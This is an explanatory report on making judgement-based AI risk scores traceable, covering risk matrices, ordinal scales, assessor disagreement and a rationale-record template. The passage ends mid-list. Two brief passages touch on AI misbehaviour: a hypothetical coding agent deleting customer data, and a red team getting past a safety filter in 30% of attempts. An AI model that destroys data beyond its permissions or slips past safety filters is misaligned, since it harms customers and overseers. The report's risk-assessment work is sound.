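# Traceability of judgement-based risk scores in AI risk assessments

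## What a risk score is and what makes it traceable

A risk assessment lists the harmful events that an activity could cause and estimates how probable and how bad each one is. Companies and public bodies that build or use artificial intelligence do this for events such as a privacy leak, a discriminatory decision or an attack planned with a model's help. Many give each risk two numerical scores. The likelihood score rates how probable the event is over a stated period, on a scale such as 1 to 5. The impact score, which some documents call "severity" or "consequence", rates how bad the event would be on a similar scale. Organisations use both scores to help decide whether a project goes ahead, gets more safeguards or stops.

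Risk scores are often judgement-based, meaning that someone reads the evidence and picks a level instead of calculating one. Such a score may be sensible, but a reader who sees only a "3" in a table cannot tell whether it came from a month of testing or a quick guess. A score is traceable if an outsider can use written records to follow it back to its evidence, assumptions, method and author.

### The risk matrix

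A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood levels along one side and impact levels along the other. Each cell holds a risk band, such as low, medium or high. Building a matrix requires a likelihood scale, an impact scale, a rule that assigns a band to each pair of levels, and a statement of what people must do about risks in each band.

The Australian Government's *Threshold assessment*, part of a form for officials who plan to use AI in a public agency, has all of these on one page. Likelihood has five levels (rare, unlikely, possible, likely and almost certain), and so does consequence (insignificant, minor, moderate, major and severe). For each of nine risks, such as unfair discrimination or damage to public confidence in the government, the official picks the two levels, looks up the resulting risk rating in a matrix and writes a rationale, ideally of no more than 200 words. If all nine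 risks are low, the responsible officer may recommend that the agency skip the full assessment. If even one is medium, the agency must complete it, unless it changes the planned use or the safeguards until every risk is low. Only six of the matrix's 25 cells are low. Moving a minor harm from "unlikely" to "possible" is therefore enough to require the full assessment, unless the agency makes such changes.

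The Australian rule is a look-up table, but many organisations multiply the two levels instead. If the Australian levels are numbered from 1 to 5, a likely event with moderate consequences (4 × 3) and a possible event with major consequences (3 × 4) both score 12, yet the table rates the first medium and the second high. This part of the table gives consequence more weight than likelihood, a choice that readers could not work out from the levels alone.

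The levels can also stand for numerical ranges. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains how departments scored the risks in the 2023 National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies for which the country plans. A department defines a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, then estimates the percentage chance that it happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks. The percentage determines a level from 1 to 5. Each level stands for chances about five times higher than the one below, and the top level begins at only 25% because every risk on the list is fairly improbable. Departments also score seven kinds of harm, such as deaths and injuries or damage to foreign relations, from 0 to 5 and combine these into one overall impact score.

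Levels of this sort form an ordinal scale, meaning that they have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. The standard definition is in JCGM's *[VIM3] 1.26 ordinal quantity*, an entry in the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's international vocabulary for measurement scientists. One of its examples is abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five. If a patient goes from 4 to 2, she hurts less, but we can't conclude that her pain has halved. Likewise, a 4 on the British likelihood scale is roughly 25 times as probable as a 2, not twice as probable. Organisations still multiply such levels, which causes some well-known defects in risk matrices.

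### Why people score AI risks by judgement

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing AI with assessing a power network. An engineer can list the network's generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each kind fails, and combine the rates. A modern neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Developers also retrain it and release new versions, so last year's failures come from a somewhat different system. Much of the harm depends on who uses the model and for what, and a test before release can only sample those uses. The worst events may never have happened before. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that assessors should place such risks in coarse bands, each covering an order of magnitude, rather than claim a precise probability.

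Data are scarce even for harms that already occur. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found malicious use of AI hard to assess because of a lack of systematic data on how common and how severe it is. So people turn to experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in which experts answer in several rounds), 272 specialists estimated how severe the harm from each of a list of AI risks would be over five years. They did this for two scenarios, one of which assumed that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Readers need to know which scenario an estimate belongs to in order to interpret it.

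*CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring scheme, includes a rule for calculating the likelihood of AI failures. It ranks each kind of failure by how often it appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Kinds in the top quarter get a likelihood of 5; rare or emerging ones may get 1 or 2. Anyone can repeat the calculation. But new kinds of failure score low because they are new, even though much of the worry about AI concerns the newest systems. The counts also depend partly on what people choose to report. The scheme still relies on judgement, because someone chose the database and the cut-offs, and the impact score starts from an assumed 4 out of 5, which the designers then adjust using outside sources. A record of how a score was reached therefore has to include these choices and adjustments.

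### What traceability is, and what it is not

In this definition, an outsider is a person who took no part in the scoring but has access to the files, such as an auditor, a regulator, or an employee who inherits the risk list two years later. "Through written records" means that a colleague's memory is not enough. The records have to lead back to the evidence (a test result, an incident log, a published study), the assumptions that connect the evidence to the event, the method used to turn them into a level, and the person or group who chose that level. Traceability is a property of a single score, so a company can have a good risk policy and still have many scores that nobody can explain.

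The word "traceability" is often used for three other properties as well. Accuracy means that the score matches the world. A likelihood score, for example, is accurate if the true probability falls within the range its level covers. Reproducibility means that different assessors using the same evidence and method reach about the same score. Public disclosure means only that people outside the organisation can read the score or the method. A score can have any one of these four properties, counting traceability, without the other three.

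Suppose an assessor rates accidental data deletion at 1 and cites, by file name and date, a log of 10,000 test runs without a deletion. The log covered only one of two servers, and deletions happened every week on the other. A colleague who trusts test runs less would have scored the risk at 3 from the same log, and the file is confidential. The score is traceable, but it is not accurate, consistent between assessors or open to the public. A reviewer who opens the log still has a fair chance of finding the mistake.

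An experienced engineer might score a risk 3 on judgement while her colleagues score it 1 and 5. If nobody records their reasons and years of operation prove her right, her score is accurate but neither reproducible nor traceable. Scores can also be reproducible merely by custom. If everyone in a department gives each new risk a 2 out of habit, the assessors will agree perfectly, with no reasons on file and no connection to the facts.

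A published scoring formula lets readers check the arithmetic, but to trace a score they also need to know how the values in it were chosen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the published safety policies of companies that train the most capable models. One company published a formula that gives each hazard between 1 and 64 points. It defines risk as likelihood × severity × observability, which it expands to frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability). The reviewers could not see how the company arrived at a value for any component, such as duration or detectability, and they gave it 0% for a precisely defined method.

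The reverse situation is common where secrecy matters. The British register is the public version of an internal assessment. The UK Cabinet Office merges the most sensitive risks into themed groups and shows each group at the average of its members' scores. Readers of the register cannot recover the individual scores from these averages, but a reviewer with security clearance could trace them if the internal files are good enough. Traceability therefore does not always require publication, and confidentiality alone does not explain why an organisation's own auditors cannot trace its scores.

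Good documentation does not guarantee agreement either. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) misleads the people who rely on it. They listed 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 countermeasures, used expert judgement to set the severities and the effects of the countermeasures, and published their materials. Five of them then separately marked which countermeasures the makers of one benchmark had adopted. All five agreed on 117 of the 196, and one or two dissented on each of the other 79. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.53, which counts as moderate. These were yes-or-no questions about public documents, answered by people who had helped build the method. Choosing a level from 1 to 5 for an event that has never happened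 is presumably harder, although the study did not test that.

A traceable score can still be wrong, but traceability matters mostly because accuracy is hard to check directly. An event with a 5% yearly chance may happen in the first year or not happen for thirty years, and neither outcome is much evidence of whether a single score was accurate. An outsider can inspect the reasons for a traceable score without waiting to see whether the event happens.

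### The stricter idea from measurement science

Measurement scientists use "traceability" more narrowly. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability* defines it as a property of a measurement result that is tied to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds to the uncertainty. For example, a technician calibrates a shop scale against a set of weights, which a laboratory has compared with more accurate ones, and so on up to a national standard and the definition of the kilogram. At every link somebody records a value and its uncertainty, and these uncertainties add to the uncertainty of any weight measured on the scale.

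Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) explain in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the definition. Only results can be traceable, not instruments or laboratories, and using a device that NIST has calibrated is not enough to make a result traceable. The provider of a result must document the chain, and the user must judge whether the claim of traceability holds. A traceable result may still be too uncertain to use, because the definition sets no limit on uncertainty. JCGM adds in a note that a traceable result may also contain mistakes.

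Values on an ordinal scale can also be traceable. On the Mohs scale, for example, a geologist finds a mineral's hardness by seeing which of ten reference minerals, from talc to diamond, it will scratch. Possolo and colleagues accept that such a value can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises, though not to the international system of units. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), on which voting opened in April 2026, keeps ordinal properties within measurement. It also lists accuracy, reproducibility and metrological traceability as three separate terms.

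A risk score from 1 to 5 is not traceable in the way a physical measurement is, because its levels have no reference objects like the minerals used to rank hardness. Written descriptions of the levels are the nearest substitute, and percentages work better than adjectives, but assessors must still judge which description fits an unprecedented event. An organisation that calls its risk scores traceable should therefore not imply that they are backed by calibrations, as measurements of mass are.

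The rest of the idea applies fairly well to risk scores. The chain has to be documented and unbroken. The thing scored needs an exact definition, and the reference, here the wording of the scale, needs a date because organisations revise their scales. Each link needs a stated uncertainty. The provider supplies this record and the user judges it. JCGM also advises that the effort spent on each input should match its contribution to the result, which is sensible for a risk list with 200 entries. Without the calibrations, traceability has the sense that the committee calls "document traceability", where the word refers to the history of an item.

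### An invented example

A hypothetical company trains AI models and sells products built on them. It rates every risk on two five-level scales, likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within a year, and each impact level has one representative loss.

| Level | Likelihood per year | Representative loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01–0.1% | $1,000 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | $30,000 |
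| 3 | 1–10% | $1 million |
| 4 | 10–50% | $30 million |
| 5 | over 50% | $1 billion |

The company multiplies the likelihood score by the impact score. Products from 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 9 medium, 10 to 14 high, and 15 to 25 extreme, which gives this matrix:

| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 5 | 5 medium | 10 high | 15 extreme | 20 extreme | 25 extreme |
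| Likelihood 4 | 4 low | 8 medium | 12 high | 16 extreme | 20 extreme |
| Likelihood 3 | 3 low | 6 medium | 9 medium | 12 high | 15 extreme |
| Likelihood 2 | 2 low | 4 low | 6 medium | 8 medium | 10 high |
| Likelihood 1 | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 low | 5 medium |

The levels only have meaning on this company's scales. On the British scale, a likelihood score of 5 for an accident starts at a 25% chance over five years. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 5.6% a year, which would score a 3 on the company's scale.

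Three risks are on the company's list, all scored by judgement:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software on its own) deletes production data | 3 | 4 | 12 | high |
| B: a chatbot discloses personal data | 4 | 3 | 12 | high |
| C: a model materially helps somebody to carry out a catastrophic attack | 1 | 5 | 5 | medium |

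## How judgement becomes a number, and what the number loses

The hypothetical company gives its coding agent (risk A) a 3 for likelihood and a 4 for impact. To reach these scores, its assessors decided which event they were scoring, gathered what they knew about it, formed an opinion, matched the opinion to a level and settled their differences. They then multiplied the two levels and looked up a band. A practised team can do all this in a few minutes, but if it writes down only the scores, it loses information at every step.

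### From scenario to band

"Deletes production data" covers both the loss of a table that an engineer restores within an hour and the permanent loss of a customer database. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* gives the example of a fire, which may hurt nobody or kill several people, making it hard to choose which pair of likelihood and consequence to enter. Both scores have to refer to the same version of the event. A team that combines the likelihood of any deletion with the consequence of the worst one will overstate the risk, and nobody can detect the error from scores of 3 and 4 alone.

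The assessors also have to keep to the scale's period, since the same risk can get a higher level over five years than over one. Splitting a risk into several entries can also lower its score. A deletion with a 4% chance a year has a likelihood score of 3, but somebody could list it as five entries, one for each of five databases, with a 0.8% chance each. Each entry would then have a likelihood score of 2 and a total score of 8, which is medium, although the agent is as dangerous as before. The Ministry calls this "accident splitting".

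Once the assessors have identified an event, they recall or look up evidence about it. Even expert groups miss things when they rely on memory. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that had each listed ways treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong. Neither team listed omitted doses, which accounted for 7 of the 22 relevant incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years, more than any other kind. Shebl and colleagues advise teams to use sources beyond their own experience. Because an unlisted risk has no score, a reviewer could not have spotted the gap from the scores, but could have spotted it from a note of the sources each team had used.

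Each assessor forms a belief from the evidence, and that belief is seldom a single number. One engineer may think the yearly chance of a deletion is about 3% but would not be surprised by 0.5% or 15%. Her colleague has studied thousands of test runs and is confident that it is between 2% and 4%. Both write down 3%. The score records each assessor's central estimate but omits the range around it and any condition attached to it, such as "if the backups work".

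Matching the belief to a level is hard because the levels often have vague or uneven definitions. On the five-level scale in the University of Bergen's *Risk acceptance criteria for probability and consequences in the HSE field* (2015), "improbable" means once every five to ten years, a factor of two. "Very probable" runs from once a year to once a month, a factor of twelve. The lowest level covers anything rarer than once in ten years and anything that "has never occurred". An assessor who applied that phrase literally to a new AI system would give the lowest likelihood to every kind of accident the system had not yet had.

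Top levels can be just as wide. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, describes a matrix that puts all losses above $20 million in its highest impact level. A loss of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo blowout, would get the same score as one of just over $20 million.

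The wording of a scale's levels can also leave gaps between them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) cites the car-safety standard ISO 26262, where one exposure level means "a few times per year" for most drivers and the next means once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that arises every other month does not clearly belong to either level. The standard also lets assessors rate exposure either by how often a situation arises or by how much of the driving time it takes up, and the choice can change the level.

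Readers then have to translate a verbal level back into a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a numerical range for each of its probability words; "very likely", for example, means a chance of at least 90%. In experiments that David Budescu and colleagues published in 2009, people who read sentences from the panel's reports often gave these words values outside the official ranges, even when they had the ranges in front of them. Defining a word in writing therefore doesn't ensure that readers interpret it as intended, and an undefined adjective in a risk list is presumably even less reliable.

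When several assessors score the same risk, they often pick different levels and have to agree on one. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists independently scored each possible failure of a cancer treatment. The team then discussed the discrepancies until it agreed, and used only the consensus scores without formally recording the differences. A consensus of 3 may therefore come from two 3s or from a 1 and a 5, and a later reader can't tell which from the score. McGregor and colleagues kept a little more of the disagreement when they reviewed AI benchmarks. Pairs of reviewers also talked until they agreed, but when a disagreement exposed an unclear description, they rewrote it and applied the new wording to all the benchmarks. Formal expert procedures go further and keep each person's original estimate.

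Multiplying the two scores then gives both A and B a 12, and the band "high" merges 10 with 12. The cut-offs between bands are judgements too. The radiotherapy team looked more closely at failures that scored 100 or more out of 1,000, partly to keep the number of failures manageable. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospitals, includes one study in which "high-risk" meant any score above 65 and another in which it started at 212.5, although their scales differed somewhat.

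Some assessors may also choose scores to get the band they want. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that give a lower band, because managers look at those risks less closely. At the hypothetical company, lowering the coding agent's impact from 4 to 3 changes the product from 12 to 9 and the band from high to medium. If the assessors recorded no reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether they chose the 3 because of the evidence or because they wanted a lower band.

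### The three risks in dollars

Because the company's scales have numerical definitions, a reader can estimate what its scores imply. The estimate requires one probability for each likelihood level. A common choice is the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the two ends of the range, which suits levels that grow by multiples. For level 3, which runs from 1% to 10%, the midpoint is about 3.2%. Multiplying the midpoint by the representative loss gives the expected loss, which is the average yearly loss over many years if nothing changed and the event happened at most once a year.

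| Risk | Score | Midpoint chance per year | Representative loss | Expected loss per year | Expected loss across the likelihood level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coding agent deletes data | 12 | 3.2% | $30 million | about $950,000 | $300,000 to $3 million |
| B: chatbot discloses personal data | 12 | 22% | $1 million | about $224,000 | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| C: model helps a catastrophic attack | 5 | 0.032% | $1 billion | about $316,000 | $100,000 to $1 million |

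A and B have the same score, but A's expected loss is more than four times B's. C's score is less than half of B's and falls in a lower band, yet C's expected loss is about 40% higher than B's.

The problem arises because one step up the impact scale multiplies the loss by about 30, while one step up the likelihood scale multiplies the chance by ten at most. Multiplying the level numbers treats a step on either scale as the same. Some matrices add the levels instead, as in an International Maritime Organization example that the Ministry reproduces. Adding is better for scales that grow by multiples, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, but it works only if a step multiplies by the same factor on both scales. Here, adding would give A and B 7 points each and C 6, so the order would stay the same.

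The last column is a reason not to rely too heavily on the midpoints. If A actually has a 1% chance of happening and B a 50% chance, B has the larger expected loss. The scores do not contain enough information to rank the two risks, so a tie at 12 does not mean they are equally serious.

Expected loss is only one way to rank risks. A company that could pay $30 million but would go bankrupt over $1 billion has good reason to rank C above A. A government may refuse to express deaths in dollars. The Australian look-up table from the previous section gives consequence extra weight in places, and that may well be deliberate. There can therefore be good reasons to depart from expected loss, but somebody should be able to state them. Multiplying level numbers also produces rankings that depart from expected loss, without anyone having decided that they should.

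### What a matrix can and cannot rank

The best-known mathematical critique is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The other pairs may fall in the same category, or in categories whose ranges overlap so that either hazard could be the larger. Cox also showed that matrices can put very different risks in one category, which he calls "range compression", and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Random pairs are a demanding test, since real risk lists may contain some obvious cases. The reversed ratings are a more serious problem because users have no way of noticing them.

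Krisper uses an example by Cox and others, based on an American military standard, to show how ratings can reverse the order of two risks. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, while another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small spills are rated negligible in severity and medium in risk, while the large spill is rated high in risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

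Matrices do worst when the frequent events are mild and the severe ones rare. Cox calls them "worse than useless" for such risks because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The hypothetical company's matrix has the same defect. Suppose the company adds two risks to its list. D, a support bot that quotes wrong refund terms, scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which gives 10 and a high rating. E, a model that reveals an unreleased product, scores 3 on both scales, which gives 9 and a medium rating. C scores 5, so the matrix ranks them D, E, C. At the midpoints, the expected losses are about $21,000 for D, $32,000 for E and $316,000 for C, which reverses the order. D and C are in the wrong order even without assuming midpoints, because D cannot cost more than $30,000 a year on average, even if it is certain to happen, while C costs at least $100,000. An AI developer's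 list probably looks similar, with many everyday errors and a few catastrophes that have never happened.

As JPT reports, Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel searched a library of petroleum engineering papers to see how risk matrices are built in practice. They found 30 papers from 2000 or later that both recommended a matrix and showed one. Most coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Five of the 30 used low numbers for the worst outcomes, and the rest used high numbers.

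The direction in which the company numbers its levels can change the ranking, even if its judgements stay the same. If it numbered them downwards, with 1 as the worst, A would score 3 × 2 = 6, B 2 × 3 = 6 and C 5 × 1 = 5. The lowest product would now mark the greatest risk, so C would move from last place to first.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also used a single multiplier to vary the width of the categories. With one exception, the order of the risks depended on the multiplier's value. They also wanted to calculate how far each published matrix distorted the differences between risks, but none of the 30 papers gave enough quantitative information. Readers of those papers could therefore see a ranking but could not check it.

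### Whether assessors agree

All of this assumes that the levels entered in the matrix are sound. Studies that compare assessors suggest that these levels often depend on who assigns them.

The two hospital teams used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, a team maps a process, lists the ways it can fail, and usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number. Both teams worked on the same two antibiotics in hospitals run by the same organisation, and they described the process in much the same way. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, and the scores differed so much that the teams would have put different failures first. Two teams are a very small sample, and some of the difference may reflect real differences between the hospitals.

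Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' scores with the hospitals' incident reports. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The one failure that a team scored 9 for probability, meaning every three or four days, was rated "rare" by the person who reported it. People who know the same wards can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more, and nobody could tell from the scores alone who was closer. The incident reports do not prove the teams wrong, because staff do not report everything and their ratings are judgements too.

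*A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* reports that poor hand-washing by nurses before they clear a patient's airway was the top-ranked risk in two hospitals, with a risk priority number of 163 in one and 480 in the other. Perhaps nurses washed their hands less carefully in the second hospital, or perhaps its team scored more harshly. The 163 is prime, so it cannot be the product of three whole-number scores from 1 to 10. The team may have averaged individual answers, but readers cannot tell from the number whether it did so before or after multiplying.

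The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software security flaws. An assessor answers set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network or whether a victim has to click on something, and a published formula turns the answers into a severity. The result is not supposed to depend on who does the scoring. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, many more assessors than in the hospital studies. Their answers to three of the questions were inconsistent, even for some of the most widespread kinds of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them scored again, and the severity changed for 68% of this group.

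That last figure matters most for traceability. The same person used the same formula, so the difference must come from how they interpreted the flaw or the question each time. Without a note of the reasons, even the assessor may be unable to reconstruct an earlier score. However, a survey may give people less time and context than they would have at work.

For AI, the nearest evidence is still the moderate agreement among the five benchmark reviewers. McGregor and colleagues traced most of the disagreements either to a reviewer's mistake or to differences over subjective points. A written reason helps with both, because a colleague can correct the mistake or debate the subjective point.

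### The case for matrices

Practitioners know most of these objections and still use matrices. Julian Talbot (2018) grants that matrices can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased, but argues that they keep a risk workshop on track, bring some consistency to priorities and prompt a discussion that is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". The Ministry values them as a quick way to direct attention and explain risks to non-specialists. Blagden (2018), in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, calls weighing severity against likelihood a valuable rule of thumb, even though he finds nine limitations in the British government's version.

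A serious argument against more careful methods is that they take time people may not have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in children's hospital care in which staff proposed 19 topics for a full FMEA. They completed eight, and seven of the others failed because the participants had no time. A company with 200 risks needs a quick way to sort them, and a matrix can do that if somebody rechecks the risks near a boundary and those with extreme consequences.

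The claim that matrices provide a shared language is weaker. Matrices give everyone the same words and numbers, but the CVSS survey and the climate experiments show that people can mean different things by them. Talbot is probably right that the discussion is often the most useful part, and a company that files only the rating keeps no record of it.

It is also unclear whether risk matrices improve decisions. Cox found little rigorous research on the question, and as of 2013 Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel had found no published scientific study showing an improvement. This lack of evidence does not prove that a simple list, or no method at all, would do better.

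Many defenders of risk matrices argue for designing them better. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, proposes logarithmic axes, which ease some of the limitations of evenly spaced ones. Duijm (2015) gives recommendations for using and designing matrices, and Baybutt (2016), in *Designing risk matrices to avoid risk ranking reversal errors*, focuses on ranking reversals.

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested some design changes to the matrix in two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw invented flood risks on the likelihood ranges of the British risk register and answered 18 questions comparing risks. In the first experiment, the average score was 7.6 with an ordinary matrix and 7.2 with a short paragraph of text, a difference that could easily be chance. Making the cells larger towards the high-risk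 corner helped slightly.

Changing the labels had a much larger effect. In the second experiment, all participants learned that each level was five times as large as the one below. Those who saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 averaged 7.6 correct answers, and those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 averaged 10.4. The gap remained large even without the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the new labels. The grid itself contributed little, since participants given text with the new labels and a separate key averaged 10.9, compared with 11.1 for those given the best matrix.

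The defence is partly right, since better labels help people read a matrix at no expense. If the company printed its midpoint percentages and dollar losses on the axes in place of 1 to 5, anyone who multiplied them would get the expected loss, and A and B would no longer tie. But the participants were reading risks that somebody else had already placed on the matrix. No choice of labels can show whether the chance of a deletion is really 3%, or why an assessor thought so. For high-consequence risks like C, the UK Ministry of Defence says a matrix can draw attention to the issue but should not be the only technique used to examine it.

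## What to record for each score

To check the hypothetical company's scores for its coding agent (risk A), 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, an outsider needs a rationale record, the written entry that gives the reasons, evidence, assumptions and author of a score. A hurried assessor might write this:

> Likelihood 3, impact 4. The agent could delete important data. We have backups and monitoring, so the team considers the risk moderate. Owner: platform team. Status: reviewed.

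Even if every sentence is true, a reader cannot tell which deletions count, what was tested or what the reviewer did. A useful entry is longer, like the invented one below, which covers both scores because they describe the same event.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent deletes production data that the company hosts for customers, and staff cannot restore it within 24 hours. |
| Period | At least one such event from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027, across all customers. |
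| Levels chosen | Likelihood 3: best estimate 5%, plausible range 0.5% to 25%. Impact 4: best estimate $25 million, range $12 million to $45 million. |
| Why not the level below | Likelihood 2 would need fewer than 1 failed restore in 300, and 60 drills cannot show that. Even a $12 million loss is 12 times the level 3 loss. |
| Why not the level above | Likelihood 4 starts at 10%, twice the best estimate. A $45 million loss is far below level 5's $1 billion. |
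| Evidence | Agent log, version 2.2, 1 January to 31 August 2026: two deletions, both restored. Restore drills, same period: 1 failure in 60. Finance memo on customer claims, 18 September 2026. |
| Assumptions | Version 2.3 deletes data as often as 2.2 did. Real restores fail as often as drills. Whatever makes the agent delete data does not also damage the backup. |
| Safeguards counted on | Nightly backups in a separate account; a confirmation prompt before any delete command. Not counted: the read-only mode planned for December. |
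| Strength of knowledge | Likelihood: weak (three events in all, and a new version). Impact: medium. |
| Author | M. Okafor, reliability engineer, 24 September 2026. |
| Reviewer | R. Lindqvist, security, 26 September 2026. Recounted the drills and read both deletion reports. |
| Dissent | T. Moreau would score likelihood 4, because most of the log comes from experienced users and new customers are less careful. |
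| What would change the score | A second failed restore; twice as many deletions; agent access to the backup account; a new major version. |
| Revision history | 3 March 2026: likelihood 2, before any deletion. 24 September 2026: likelihood 3, after deletions on 14 April and 9 July. |

Two deletions in eight months is a rate of three a year, and one failure in 60 drills is a rate of about 1.7%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of about 5% that a deletion becomes permanent. An outsider with the log and the drill results can quickly repeat the calculation and see how little data it uses. If two of the 60 drills had failed, the estimate would be 10%, where likelihood level 4 begins, and risk A would score 16 and move from high to extreme.

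### What each field is for

The scenario and the period define the single event that both scores refer to. The 24-hour limit excludes deletions that an engineer repairs the same afternoon, and the words "across all customers" mean that no one can split the risk into a small entry for each customer.

The two explanations of why the neighbouring levels do not fit are probably the most useful part of the entry. A reason such as "The agent has deleted data before" would support a 2, a 3 or a 4 equally well. To rule out a 4, the assessor has to compare the evidence with the threshold for level 4.

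Each piece of evidence needs a product version and a date because AI products change often. For example, a log may cover version 2.2 when customers now use 2.3. The score then depends on the two versions behaving alike, which nobody would notice without the version numbers.

The assumption about backups matters most of the three, because multiplying the deletion rate by the failure rate works only if the two are independent. A flaw that made the agent delete a database together with its backup would make the true chance much higher than 5%, and ordinary drills would not reveal it. If somebody later moves the backups into an account that the agent can reach, a colleague can search the recorded lists of safeguards for every score that relied on the separation.

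The reviewer's line describes what she did, because "reviewed" alone could mean that she redid the calculation or only opened the file. The dissent records an argument that a consensus score alone would have hidden. For the last two fields, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that teams define in advance which events trigger a reassessment, such as a major model update or a newly discovered exploit, and name somebody to start it. Keeping the old score in the history shows readers that the likelihood rose after two real deletions, not after a change of staff or mood.

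The core items on this list are conventional in information security, where, according to McGregor and colleagues, established practice already requires assessors to specify the purpose, scope, assumptions, information sources and analysis models. Filling in fourteen fields for each of 200 risks would take a lot of writing, so a company could write short entries for clearly low risks and reserve full ones for risks near a boundary or with extreme consequences.

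### Tracing rules from probabilistic risk assessment

The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear and space engineering that estimates how likely each chain of events is to end in an accident. Assessors follow a chain from a feature of the AI system, such as a skill or an access right, to a harm in society. For every chain, they must document eight things in a spreadsheet called the Risk Assessment Entry Log.

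| Required for each chain | Nearest field in the company's record |
|---|---|
| The feature that starts the chain, and the main steps to the harm | Scenario |
| Key assumptions and their justifications | Assumptions |
| Quality and relevance of the evidence | Evidence; strength of knowledge |
| Known uncertainties and possible biases | Strength of knowledge; dissent |
| Severity and likelihood levels for the relevant steps | Levels chosen |
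| The part of society affected, such as infrastructure or public health | None |
| How sensitive the result is to critical assumptions | What would change the score |
| Reasons for any mechanism assumed to spread or amplify the harm, or for any interaction between features | Assumptions |

The list has no line for explaining why the neighbouring level does not fit, or for naming a reviewer. A separate header records the assessors' names, the system's safeguards, the date, the time frame and the version. The header also records the assessors' level of access, from sending queries to the model to inspecting its internal parameters, and how many versions the assessment covers, from a single build to a whole product series. Adding these last two entries would improve most company records.

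Assessors estimate the likelihood of a long chain of events by dividing it into steps. In the simplest case, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. For example, risk C at the hypothetical company is that a model materially helps a catastrophic attack. An assessor might estimate a 50% chance that the model offers real help, a 1% chance that a capable group tries within the year, and a 10% chance that the group then succeeds. The product is 0.05%, which is likelihood level 1. A reviewer who puts the last step at 30% gets 0.15%, which is level 2, and risk C then scores 10 and becomes high. The assessor and reviewer can then discuss that one estimate instead of the whole scenario.

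Assessors record a test result under the step it is relevant to. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a red team (testers who play the attacker) gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The assessor considers how closely the test resembled the scenario, then records the 30% as partial evidence for the step "circumvention of safety guidelines", not as the likelihood of the harm.

Severity has six levels, which begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents in money, jobs and other damage. The boundaries above 1 are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on). Each multiplier is larger than the last, to reflect how harm from AI might cascade through society. Likelihood has nine levels. The highest covers chances of 10% or more over the assessment's time frame, and most of the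 others cover a range ten times lower than the one above. A fixed table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

These tables contain several apparent slips:

- No likelihood level covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.
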